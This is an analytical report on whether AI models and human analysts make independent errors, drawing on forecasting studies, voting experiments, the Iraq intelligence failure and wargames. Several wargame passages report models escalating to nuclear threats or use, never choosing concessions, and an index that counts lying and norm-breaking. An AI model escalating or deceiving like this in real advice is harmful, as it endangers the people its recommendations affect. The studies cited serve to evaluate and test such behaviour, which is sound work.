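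0.21 / (0.21 + 0.04) = 0.84

These forecasters share no bias at all, yet by this measure they look more alike than Spiro's models.

Spiro's other results allow a rough estimate of how much the shared outcome contributes to the correlation. After subtracting each model's constant lean towards "yes", the variance of the three models' errors averages about 0.16. The combined forecast of Metaculus's human users had a mean squared error of 0.084 on the same questions. If all of this human error came from unforeseeable events, those events would also contribute 0.084 to the models' errors and would by themselves produce a correlation of about 0.5. The correlation between the models' own misjudgements would also be about 0.5. If the events were more foreseeable, more of the 0.77 would be due to the models, so their misjudgements correlate somewhere between 0.5 and 0.77. Part of this correlation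 comes from a shared lack of information, since the human forecasters could follow the news and the models could not.

Spiro's claim that the models' correlation is three to five times that of human forecasters has even weaker support. Spiro takes the human range of 0.1 to 0.3 from a 2014 article by Mannes, Soll and Larrick without saying how they measured it. People answering Spiro's questions would be very unlikely to show a correlation that low. If unforeseeable events contributed 0.084 to the squared error, a correlation of 0.3 would imply a total squared error of about 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. The human figure probably comes from more predictable questions or a different measure, so it is not a sound basis for saying that models are several times more alike.

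Suppose a human-only cell were as accurate as the model and its misjudgements were entirely its own. On questions as unpredictable as Spiro's, its errors could still have a correlation of about 0.5 with the model's, because both would miss the same unforeseeable events. The favourable value of 0.3 in the earlier comparison between a cell and a second model may therefore be unrealistically low for such questions. The cell could still be the more independent channel, since those events also contribute to the second model's correlation of 0.77.

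### What happens when models vote

The simplest way to use several models as checks on each other is to take their most common answer. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* with fifteen models and 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote missed an available correct answer on about 14% of them.

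Manrique and colleagues attribute the majority vote's loss to Gemini to correlated errors. They report that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though this overstates the overlap if it includes questions that only one or two models failed. The fifteen models were right 74.6% of the time on average, and fifteen independent models with that accuracy would produce a correct majority on roughly 98% of the questions. The vote was right on only 84.3%, mainly because of shared errors. The table of results suggests that the vote also lost to Gemini because weak models had as many votes as strong ones. Still, the vote beat the average model by nearly ten points, and only four of the fifteen models did better alone, so a government that didn't know which model was best would have gained from using the vote.

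When models differ in accuracy, a vote among them can do worse than the best model alone, even when their errors overlap less. In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) reanalysed the answers of seven older models to 555 multiple-choice questions. The average error correlation was 0.285, which makes the seven models equivalent to 2.58 independent ones. The most common answer was right 88.6% of the time, counting ties as errors, while the best model was right 95.3% of the time. Weighting each model by its record in the relevant subject, measured only on questions outside the group being tested, raised the vote's accuracy to 96.2%, less than one point above the best model. This method also needs a good supply of past questions with known answers in each subject, which a service lacks for mobilisations.

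*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that engineers once hoped several teams writing the same program separately would produce versions that rarely failed together, so that voting among them would catch errors. Knight and Leveson tested the idea on 27 independently written programs and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with the same training, programming language and reference books tend to misread a specification in the same way.

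Nogueira and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with programs written by twelve language models for 224 problems in five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then counted how often pairs of the remaining programs failed the same tests. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would produce. The share rose to 72% on edge cases, meaning inputs at the limits of what a problem allows. Choosing the majority's output from five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference to how often programs failed together, so an analyst who tells the same model to "think differently" shouldn't expect an independent check. The edge-case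 result is a greater worry for a cabinet, because if it carries over, checks would fail together most often in unusual crises, when the cabinet most needs them.

Voting helps when the models are equally good. Chen compared three models of similar accuracy with three attempts by the best single model, so that a weak model could not lower the result. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated attempts by the same model. The mixed group was more accurate in all sixty ways of dividing the data, by an average of 2.7 points. On mathematics problems, where the correlation between different models' errors was 0.59, the advantage shrank to 2 points and could have been due to chance.

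### Why the estimates run from 0.3 to 0.8

| Study | Task | What the researchers correlated | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nee and colleagues | Multiple choice, seven models | Right or wrong | 0.29 |
| Chen | Hard multiple choice, fifteen models | Right or wrong | 0.38 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Choosing the better of two answers, frontier models from different providers | Right or wrong | 0.42 |
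| Chen | Mathematics, 67 models | Right or wrong | 0.53 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Rough estimates of quantities, fifteen small models | Size and direction of error | 0.59 |
| Spiro | Yes-or-no forecasts, three models | Probability minus outcome | 0.77 |

Much of the variation comes from how the correlation is measured. Chen's 0.53, for example, describes the same answers as the 0.78 between hidden scores. The small models' correlation was 0.59 for single answers. It rose to 0.83 when the researchers averaged each model's repeated answers to a question, which removes random variation, and fell back to about 0.65 when they limited the influence of extreme questions.

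The lowest correlations between models' errors are low partly because the models differ in accuracy. In Nee and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong on 4.7% of questions and Mistral 7B on 36.8%. Even if Mistral had failed every question that Gemini failed, the correlation between their errors could not have exceeded 0.29, because Mistral would also have failed many questions that Gemini got right. An average over pairs like this one is therefore weak evidence about two equally strong models. The same limit may have contributed to the correlation of 0.07 between frontier and open-weight judges.

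The task also matters, since forecasts include unforeseeable events and exam questions don't. The effect of model age is harder to isolate because the studies by Spiro and by Nee and colleagues, which used models that are now old, also differ in task and measure. Chen's larger pool includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both available by June 2026, and its models still failed together more often than the usual statistics predicted.

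Adding a second developer's model helps somewhat, but less than one might expect from the number of developers. Asking the same model again is close to useless as a check, with correlations of 0.80 in Chen's test and 0.91 among the small models. Using a different model is a real improvement, but whether it comes from a different developer matters much less. In Chen's fifteen-model pool, the average correlation on a broad mix of questions was 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different families. On the harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Among the small models, the researchers could not detect any difference between families.

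*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reached a similar result by experiment. The researchers expected an auditing model from a different family to share fewer errors with the model it was checking, but it didn't. Of all the pairs of different models, one of Google's Gemma models and a Qwen model made the most similar errors. An auditor's usefulness was better predicted by how much its errors differed from those of the model it checked. Across six arrangements, the one whose errors least resembled the original judge's improved accuracy by 10 points, and the one whose errors most resembled them improved it by 3. The difference came from pairing a model that was reluctant to commit to an answer with a decisive one. Six arrangements and two judges are a small sample, but a service could apply the idea cheaply by testing several candidates against its main model and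 choosing the one whose errors differ most, whichever company developed it.

For the cabinet, a correlation of 0.42 between two comparable frontier models is probably a better starting point than 0.77, because it is based on right and wrong answers, and a missed attack is a wrong answer. In the earlier example, where each channel misses a hundred of a thousand real attacks, the two models would miss about 48 of the same attacks, so the second would catch roughly half of those the first missed. No study has measured this overlap with actual mobilisations.

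## What analysts without AI get wrong together

The US intelligence services made a shared mistake in October 2002, before analysts had language models to consult. Their joint assessment, a National Intelligence Estimate, concluded that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical ones and no evidence that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear programme after 1991. President George W. Bush appointed a commission to investigate, and its *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) traces how separate teams reached the same wrong answers.

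### The evidence behind the agreement

The claim that Iraq made biological agents in mobile plants came almost entirely from one Iraqi, whom the intelligence services code-named Curveball. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) recounts that Curveball arrived in Germany in November 1999, asked for asylum and told his story to the German foreign intelligence service. The Germans passed their reports to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which passed them to the CIA. By then his statements, made in a mixture of English and Arabic, had been translated into German and back into English. The Germans did not let the CIA question him or read the original transcripts, and only one American met him before the invasion.

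The DIA circulated almost a hundred of Curveball's reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The estimate attributed the mobile plants to several sources, but the three besides Curveball had supplied only one report each. One was an asylum seeker who later recanted. Another came through an Iraqi exile group, and the DIA had declared him a fabricator in May 2002. It didn't recall his report, though, and analysts began using it again two months later. The third report came through a foreign service that refused to identify the source.

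Clandestine reports too often described one source in different ways, which led analysts to believe that more people had corroborated a claim than had. Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005), a team of former senior intelligence officers who reviewed the same period for the head of the CIA, describe this problem in *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the plants exist, and that a source is three times as likely to describe them if they exist as if they don't. One such source raises the chance to 43%. Four independent sources would raise it to 95%, because each multiplies the odds by three. An analyst who mistakes one person for four will therefore be 95% sure when the evidence supports only 43%.

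More agencies supported the nuclear judgment. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and the CIA concluded that they were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The DIA and the agencies responsible for intercepted communications and satellite imagery agreed. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, added that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident. But the centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own 81-millimetre rocket, which the tubes matched exactly.

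The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were for rockets. It still agreed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme, partly because of reports, based on forged documents, that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. The CIA and DIA would not have reached that judgment without the tubes. The estimate's phrase "most agencies believe" therefore combined two arguments that contradicted each other on the main piece of evidence. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the conclusion.

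Curveball's reports also affected the judgment about chemical weapons. A senior analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been moving towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons programme. The reports pushed them back the other way, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. Curveball's false account thus raised confidence in two findings that a reader would have thought were separate.

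### How the analysts came to agree

A shared source accounts for only part of the failure, because analysts also explained away evidence against Curveball and against the centrifuge theory. The agencies had discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that they had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme, and they did not want to be fooled again. When satellite images showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the mobile plants used, analysts speculated that the wall was a temporary structure Iraq had put up to deceive them. A CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges.

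The CIA's nuclear analysts told the commission that only a reliable, very well-placed human source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. According to *Senators Find Fault With Pre-war Iraq Intelligence* (2004), the chairman of the Senate's intelligence committee described a "groupthink" that affected intelligence collectors and managers as well as analysts.

Analysts can also mistake a change in their own side's intelligence collection for a change in the other side's activity. From 2001 through 2002, the United States more than doubled its collection of satellite images of suspected Iraqi weapons sites, but the analysts did not know the size of the increase. Much of the increased activity they reported at these sites may have been an increase in the number of pictures.

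Deference to seniors is harder to document. Analysts all told the commission that political pressure had never led them to change a judgment, though one witness conceded that the Department of Energy had not wanted to say before the war that Iraq wasn't rebuilding its programme. In late 2002 some CIA operations officers doubted Curveball, but managers either trusted the analysts over them or thought the doubts too weak to pass upwards. According to Prados, a CIA division chief says he warned the agency's director and deputy director, but both men deny it.

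The agencies also settled their positions together, at a coordination meeting. This can do harm even when everybody is candid. Spiro cites work by Lorenz and colleagues showing that merely seeing one another's estimates can make people's estimates less varied and their average less accurate. By the formula for the effective number of channels, the cabinet's cell of six analysts is equivalent to three independent analysts if their errors have a correlation of 0.2, but to only one and a half if talking first raises the correlation to 0.6. Each analyst should therefore write down a separate judgment before the cell's first meeting.

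Allied services provided less independent confirmation than their number suggested. They had shared reports extensively without identifying the sources, so several services could rely on the same person and appear to confirm one another. The commission gives this as one reason Western services seemed unanimous about Iraq. The British were more careful about the tubes, noting that no definitive intelligence linked them to a nuclear programme.

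The people who came closest to the truth had examined the evidence themselves. The Department of Energy published the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket in August 2001. As soon as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, reviewed the Niger documents, it concluded that they were forgeries. One referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA could have examined the same papers in October 2002 but did not until early 2003.

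A separate team might not have helped. Kerr and colleagues found that the agencies' political and cultural analysis of Iraq was largely separate from their weapons analysis, and that its forecasts of conditions after Saddam Hussein's fall were good. But the commission doubted that the regional analysts would have corrected the weapons judgments, because they too assumed that Saddam would not have destroyed his stocks.

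### Measuring shared error among people

Inquiries concentrate on failures, so the Iraq case can't show how often human channels fail together. Measuring that requires scores on many questions. As explained earlier, the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for individual forecasters is not comparable with the 0.77 between models.

Spiro's data nearly allow a fair comparison, because they include human and model forecasts on the same 568 questions. But Spiro reports question-by-question correlations only between models. Each human forecast is also a single figure combining the views of at least twenty people, so it can't show how similar individuals' forecasts are.

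Spiro's other results give an idea of what the correlation between people and models might be. Suppose again that the human crowd's mean squared error of 0.084 came entirely from unforeseeable events, which the models missed too. The variance of the models' errors was about 0.16, so the correlation between the crowd's errors and a model's would be

0.084 / √(0.084 × 0.16) ≈ 0.72

People and models would then look almost as alike as two models do, even though they shared no misjudgements. By the inclusion rule, 0.72 is also the point at which a model stops improving the crowd's forecast, as expected if the crowd already knows everything that can be known. The crowd presumably makes some misjudgements, and if the models don't share them, the true correlation is lower.

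### What models learned from people, and people from models

Spiro also tested whether models and people are biased in the same direction on the same topics. The table shows how many percentage points, on average, models and people overstated the chance of "yes". It separates questions settled before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, from later ones.

| Topic | Questions before / after | Models | People, before | People, after |
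|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 / 11 | +7.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 |
| Health | 34 / 6 | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 |
| Society | 31 / 15 | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 |
| Technology | 16 / 8 | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 |

Across the five topics, the models' leanings correlated at 0.87 with those of people before ChatGPT, and Spiro infers that the models inherited human biases from their training text. The evidence is thin. With only five topics, the correlation has a p-value of 0.053, just short of the usual standard for significance. Much of the correlation comes from sixteen technology questions, and without that topic it falls to about 0.55. The comparison also shares the flaw that inflates the 0.77, because people and models answered many of the same questions. If a run of events unexpectedly failed to happen, both would appear to lean towards "yes".

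After ChatGPT appeared, the correlation fell to −0.28. This could mean people had learned to correct for the models' habits, but Spiro's test found no significant change, and some topics had very few questions. The crowd's typical error was about 29 points, so an average over nineteen geopolitical questions has a standard error of nearly seven points, and the drop from +6.8 to −6.5 may be partly or wholly chance.

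If Spiro's inference is right, withholding AI from a cell would not remove the biases that people and models share. Both groups might overstate the chance that a build-up ends in war, and the adjudicator could mistake their agreement for confirmation. The cell would still help against errors the models introduce, such as a misread document. Spiro worries more about people who consult models, because a forecaster with a biased view may meet a colleague who disagrees, whereas a model that learned the same bias will tend to confirm it. This is plausible, but Spiro did not test it.

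Spiro did look for signs that people had begun to follow the models. For 179 questions on Metaculus, the study compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after the start of February 2023. The crowd had moved in the models' direction (a correlation of 0.20, p = 0.007). But forecasts normally move towards the eventual outcome as news arrives, and the models' forecasts often pointed that way too. Spiro separated the two influences with a regression:

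shift = a + b₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + b₂ × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

The coefficient b₂ measures any movement of the crowd towards the models beyond the effect of events. It was 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.027 to 0.073, so Spiro detected no effect. If the models were twenty points above the crowd, the estimate implies that the crowd would move about half a point towards them, or about a point and a half at the top of the interval.

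The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough, but the standard calculation gives about 1,300. Timing is a greater limitation, because the comparison ended about two months after ChatGPT's release and the models' forecasts came from versions released later. We can therefore infer little from the result about analysts who now use models every day.

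### How accurate people are without AI

In Spiro's study, the human crowd, working without models, was more accurate than all three models. Its mean squared error was 0.084, against 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. After Spiro removed the questions the models had probably recalled, the crowd's error was 0.100, against 0.212 to 0.248. But those models are now old, and unlike the people, they could not read the news.

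Douven's comparison uses newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and accounts for the difference in access to news. The models had no web search, so Douven compared them with prices on Manifold, a market where people bet play money on future events, on the date each model's training data ended. The traders' information was then about as old as the model's, and the models were still substantially less accurate. Some traders may have used AI, so this is not a pure measure of unaided people. A service's model would also have the latest reports in its prompt, which Douven's models lacked.

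Earlier results were more favourable to the models. Douven cites a tournament in which Schoenegger and colleagues found that the median forecast of twelve models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. The tournament had only 31 questions, too few to rule out a sizeable difference. Spiro notes that in Metaculus's 2024 and 2025 tournaments, AI entrants improved steadily but stayed behind the site's elite forecasters.

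None of these comparisons includes the models released since the spring of 2026, so a government should not assume that people still lead on geopolitical questions, especially as the gap in the Metaculus tournaments was closing.

They also compare models with crowds, and the cabinet's cell has only six people. Its small size may be a modest handicap. If people's misjudgements correlate at 0.2, the cell's errors would be only about 29% larger than an unlimited crowd's. A good forecasting site's advantage may come more from its people, who have practice and published track records, than from their number. Analysts, though, have secret reports that volunteers don't see. Only a test on current questions would show how much accuracy a particular cell gives up.

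### Whether the channel stays human-only

Analysts are under pressure to use AI. According to The Decoder, the CIA tested 300 AI projects in a year and plans AI assistants for all its analytic platforms. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an unnamed US official with access to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The official has told staff not to bring in any product they haven't run through AI at least once, partly to force them to learn the skill. A service whose managers adopted this rule would have to explicitly exempt any human-only cell.

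Another official told Vincent that a personal Claude account at home does in twenty minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official did not describe putting government material into the account. One person's estimate can't show how common undeclared use is, though it does show why an analyst with thirty-six hours and a hundred reports to read would be tempted. Classified reports would be hard to take home, but an analyst could easily ask a general question, such as how often exercises on this border have turned into invasions, and would bring the model's view back into the cell.

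Even a cell that strictly follows its rule against using AI may receive evidence that AI has already selected or translated, which makes the cell less independent. According to The Cipher Brief, for example, automated translation helps the National Security Agency choose which intercepts its analysts read.

If even one or two analysts use AI without declaring it, the group becomes a much less independent check on the model. Suppose the six analysts and the model are equally accurate, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of 0.2. The error in the analysts' average then has a correlation of 0.35 with the model's error, higher than 0.2 because averaging cancels much of each analyst's individual error. If one analyst adopts the model's estimate, the correlation rises to 0.58. If two do, it reaches 0.76, about what Spiro found between models from different developers.

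The adjudicator would still receive an assessment from six people who officially don't use AI. The service could detect the problem by having the cell and the model forecast the same routine questions and checking whether the correlation between their errors rises. About fifty questions should be enough to show a rise from 0.35 to 0.76, since the likely ranges around those values, roughly 0.08 to 0.57 and 0.61 to 0.86, don't overlap.

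## What crisis simulations show about people and models

Most of the correlations so far come from forecasting sites and exam questions, which are very different from a cabinet deciding whether to call up its reserves. Wargames, in which players choose how to respond to an invented crisis, are closer to that kind of decision, and researchers can run the same wargame with people and with models.

### Experts and models in the same crisis

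*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a US carrier strike group meets many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The 214 players had backgrounds in universities, the military, government and intelligence, and played in 48 teams, each advising the US president. In the first move, each team recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The second move began after the president had used the weapon, regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired and caused casualties among the militia. The team then planned what to do next. The two moves offered 21 possible actions.

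The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all older OpenAI models. In each of 80 games per set-up, a single model wrote the whole discussion of an imaginary six-person team and then stated the team's choices. For GPT-3.5, there was no statistically significant difference from the experts in how often it chose 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, the gap on an action that half the teams choose has to reach about 18 percentage points to be significant, so these counts are generous estimates of agreement.

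The model that matched the experts on the most actions was not the most cautious. Of the three, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to fire at Chinese vessels, and it fired more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation. All three models came from the same developer, so the experiment can't show what a model from a second developer would add.

The imaginary teams were also unlike real ones. Their members made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the model to have them disagree. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the choices. At least with these models, a service that asked one model to play six analysts would in effect have received only one opinion.

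Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this game with newer models. The closest later comparison, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), used four simulations that US graduate students had already played. Three were about tensions in the Arctic, in the Middle East and around Taiwan, and the fourth was about a wildfire in the United States. Student groups represented countries or organisations and picked one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, received the same briefings and menus.

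In the first round, the models matched the students' choices between 25% (Grok) and 54% (Gemini) of the time. In the second round, which only three of the simulations had, the range fell to 16–33%. Picking at random from three to six options would match the students 17–33% of the time, so the models did little better than chance in that round.

The six models agreed with one another slightly more than they agreed with the students. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.41, and the score fell to 0.39 when the students were included. Including the students adds six pairs to the models' fifteen, so the drop implies an agreement of roughly 0.34 between students and models. This small gap is based on 63 student decisions in the first round and 45 in the second. With only one set of student decisions, we also don't know how often a second group of students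 would have agreed with the first, so we can't say whether models differ from people more than people differ from each other.

### Models against models

Other researchers have compared models directly, without human players. *AI Arms and Influence* reports a nuclear tournament in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Every turn, each player predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions were on a scale from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, which scored 1,000.

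The differences between the models depended heavily on time pressure. In games with no deadline, GPT-5.2's highest point in a typical game was 175, which is nuclear posturing, while Claude's was about 850, a threat of strategic nuclear attack. In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2's figure rose to 900 and Claude's stayed at about 850. The deadline games are more relevant to a cabinet with thirty-six hours to decide, but there were only twelve of them, and their scenarios differed from the others in more than the deadline. Some of the other differences between the models could easily be chance. For example, each model led a state 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself, and Claude used tactical nuclear weapons on 12 of those occasions, Gemini on 11 and GPT-5.2 on 9.

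None of the models chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when losing. The mildest action they took was returning to the starting line, which made up 6.9% of their choices. If models advise cabinets the way they play, consulting a model from a second or third developer would not add a concession to the cabinet's options.

The game's design may explain some of this behaviour. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. Earlier studies had led League and Dawson to expect more escalation. An article in War on the Rocks argues that games between models teach us about models and very little about conflicts that people control. This is a serious objection to using such games to predict wars, but it matters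 less to a service choosing a second model, which wants to know how models behave.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of answers. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose whether to avoid escalation, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. Eight models answered every prompt five times, producing about 380,000 responses. The share of escalation answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Of the 28 pairs of models, 27 differed significantly.

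These differences did not carry over to related subjects. DeepSeek and GLM gave the most similar answers on escalation but were far apart on arms control. Asked whether a state should seek its own nuclear weapons, every model almost always answered no, and no pair differed significantly. A service that chose its second model because it disagreed with the first about escalation might find that the two agree on other subjects.

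Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over Greenland. Each game lasted five rounds, with eight possible actions. When the prompt presented a US acquisition as a real possibility, the share of escalatory actions rose from 10.7% to 28.6%, with an increase in all eight models. A prompt that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought the share back to 10.9%.

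The archive mixes real model answers with output from a mock program, so the data need care. None of the Danish or Chinese games has been confirmed as real, and Adl and Williams base their main conclusions on the English games. But the size of that sample shows that it still includes 317 mock games and 70 uncertain ones, about 15% of the total. The rise under coercion is probably too large for these games to explain, but the smaller differences between models are less secure.

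If the result holds, a service needs to word its questions carefully. An official who asks every channel "How should we respond to the coming attack?" may push all the models towards escalation, whoever made them.

### Differences that one model also shows

Two models may give different advice for reasons that would also make one model's answers vary. The simplest is chance, since a model usually picks its words partly at random. In the nuclear benchmark, a model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed only 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

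These figures give a minimum for how often two identical runs differ. Five answers form ten pairs. If one answer differs from the other four, four of the ten pairs disagree, and any wider split makes at least six pairs disagree. At least four answers agreed on 67% of prompts, so exactly four agreed on 24%, and the split was wider on 33%. The share of disagreeing pairs is therefore at least

0.24 × 0.4 + 0.33 × 0.6 ≈ 0.29

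A service that put an escalation question once to each of two copies of the same model would thus get different answers at least 29% of the time, on average. If models from two developers disagree on a third of questions, the disagreement may reflect little more than this run-to-run variation. Asking each model several times and comparing the mix of answers removes most of the problem. Jensen and colleagues used that kind of comparison to find that 27 of 28 pairs differ.

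The language of the prompt can matter even more. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. The country was losing, level or already winning. Each model answered thirty times in each of four languages. The prompt said that the leadership expected to win and did not mention civilians or morality, so the launch rates are weak evidence of what a model would advise in a real crisis, and the changes in those rates are more informative.

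Settings also affect how a model behaves in a simulation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran a fourteen-day wargame with a small model from the French company Mistral playing all eight countries. They varied the instructions in its prompt and its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. The table compares the effects of such changes with the effect of switching models.

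| What changed | Study | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: Claude Sonnet to GPT-5.2, level game | Touchent | Nuclear launches | 93% | 100% |
| Model: Claude Sonnet to GPT-5.2, winning game | Touchent | Nuclear launches | 40% | 100% |
| Language: English to Japanese, Claude Sonnet, level game | Touchent | Nuclear launches | 93% | 17% |
| Added instruction to reason in English, Claude Sonnet, winning game | Touchent | Nuclear launches | 40% | 93% |
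| Model: ERNIE to GLM | Jensen and colleagues | Nuclear threat or use | 8% | 23% |
| State advised: United States to North Korea, average of eight models | Jensen and colleagues | Nuclear threat or use | 10% | 31% |
| Temperature: 1 to 0.01, small Mistral model | Elbaum and Panter | Escalation score | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| Added instruction to consider de-escalation, small Mistral model | Elbaum and Panter | Escalation score | 6.4 | 2.8 |

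In the level game, Claude Sonnet's choices in Japanese differed far more from its own choices in English than from GPT-5.2's. Translation can't be the whole explanation, because when Touchent kept the winning game's prompt in English, Claude launched 37% of the time when told to reason in Japanese and 93% when told to reason in English. Language had little effect on the five models that recommended a launch in almost every case.

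This complicates the comparison for a service whose staff put the question to the second model in their own words, because any disagreement between the two models may come from the wording. The staff can check by giving the first model the same wording. If the first model's answer changes, the service has learned that its advice depends on the phrasing. That is useful to know, but finding it out does not require a second supplier.

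### Disagreement and independent error

Even with noise and differences in wording removed, these studies can't show whether two models would catch each other's mistakes, because they record what each player recommended and nobody knows which recommendation was right. Researchers could measure error correlations between models on exam questions only because those questions had an answer key.

The rate at which models disagree can't substitute for knowing the outcomes, for the same reason that diversity scores can mislead. If two models disagree on 20% of yes-or-no questions, each might be wrong 10% of the time and never together, or each might be wrong 30% of the time and share two-thirds of their mistakes. We can't tell which is true from the disagreement rate alone.

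Agreement between models is equally hard to interpret. The eight models that escalated when the United States threatened to take Greenland may all have overreacted, or they may have responded sensibly to a worse situation. Likewise, Jensen and colleagues point out that giving different states different advice may be strategically appropriate, because some states threaten early nuclear use as a matter of policy.

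A recommendation also combines a judgment about the facts with a judgment about what matters. Suppose an adviser thinks the chance of an attack is p, the harm of being unprepared for one is L, and the harm of a needless call-up is C. Calling up the reserves makes sense when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means

p > C / (C + L)

An adviser who thinks being unprepared is three times as bad as a needless call-up will recommend a call-up when the chance of an attack is above 25%. An adviser who thinks the two are equally bad will recommend one only above 50%. If both put the chance at 40%, they will give opposite advice even though they share the same estimate and any error in it. Two advisers with the 25% threshold will both recommend a call-up if one puts the chance at 30% and the other at 90%, even though they disagree widely about how likely an attack is.

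In the nuclear tournament, each player chose actions and forecast the other's moves, so the two players never forecast the same thing. The hawk and dove labels are based on the models' actions, and the models may differ mostly in how they weigh the harms rather than in their forecasts. A second channel should therefore give the cabinet a probability of attack, separately from any advice about what to do.

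### What a test with known outcomes would need

Testing whether errors are independent requires questions with a factual answer by a set date, such as whether any of the five brigades will cross the border within fourteen days. Each model would answer several times, with its version, settings and prompt language fixed. The questions would have to include build-ups that ended quietly as well as those that ended in war, because otherwise a channel that always predicts war would look perfect.

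The outcomes of past crises are already known, but the service has to keep the models from recognising the cases. For the nuclear benchmark, experts took situations from the scholarly literature and rewrote them so that they no longer described a particular case. The service could disguise real crises in the same way, ask the models to name each one, and drop any they recognise. The service's own archive of mobilisations that never became public is a better source, provided that analysts who worked on them do not take part.

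Another weakness of archives is that the outcome may depend on what the government did. If a cabinet called up its reserves and the neighbour then cancelled its attack, the record shows no attack, and every channel that warned of one appears to have been wrong. Counting these warnings as shared errors makes the channels' mistakes look more alike than they are.

Live forecasts avoid the problem of memory but take time. A reasonably precise correlation needs three hundred questions, which would take thirty weeks at ten a week. The developer may replace the model in the meantime, and Jensen and colleagues stress that their findings hold only for the versions they tested. A service could go faster by asking about many small events, such as whether an exercise will end on the announced day or a particular unit will return to its barracks. That would require the large assumption that a model that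 does well on routine movements also does well when an enemy is trying to deceive it.

### Whether a foreign model would add diversity

Adl and Williams describe the difference they found between Chinese and Western models as modest, even though the two groups' developers train on different text and answer to different governments. Under the coercion prompt, the three Chinese models averaged about 0.23 on an index that combines escalation with lying and breaking norms, and the five Western models averaged about 0.16. The Western models alone ranged from 0.08 for Claude to 0.21 for Grok, which scored slightly higher than China's DeepSeek.

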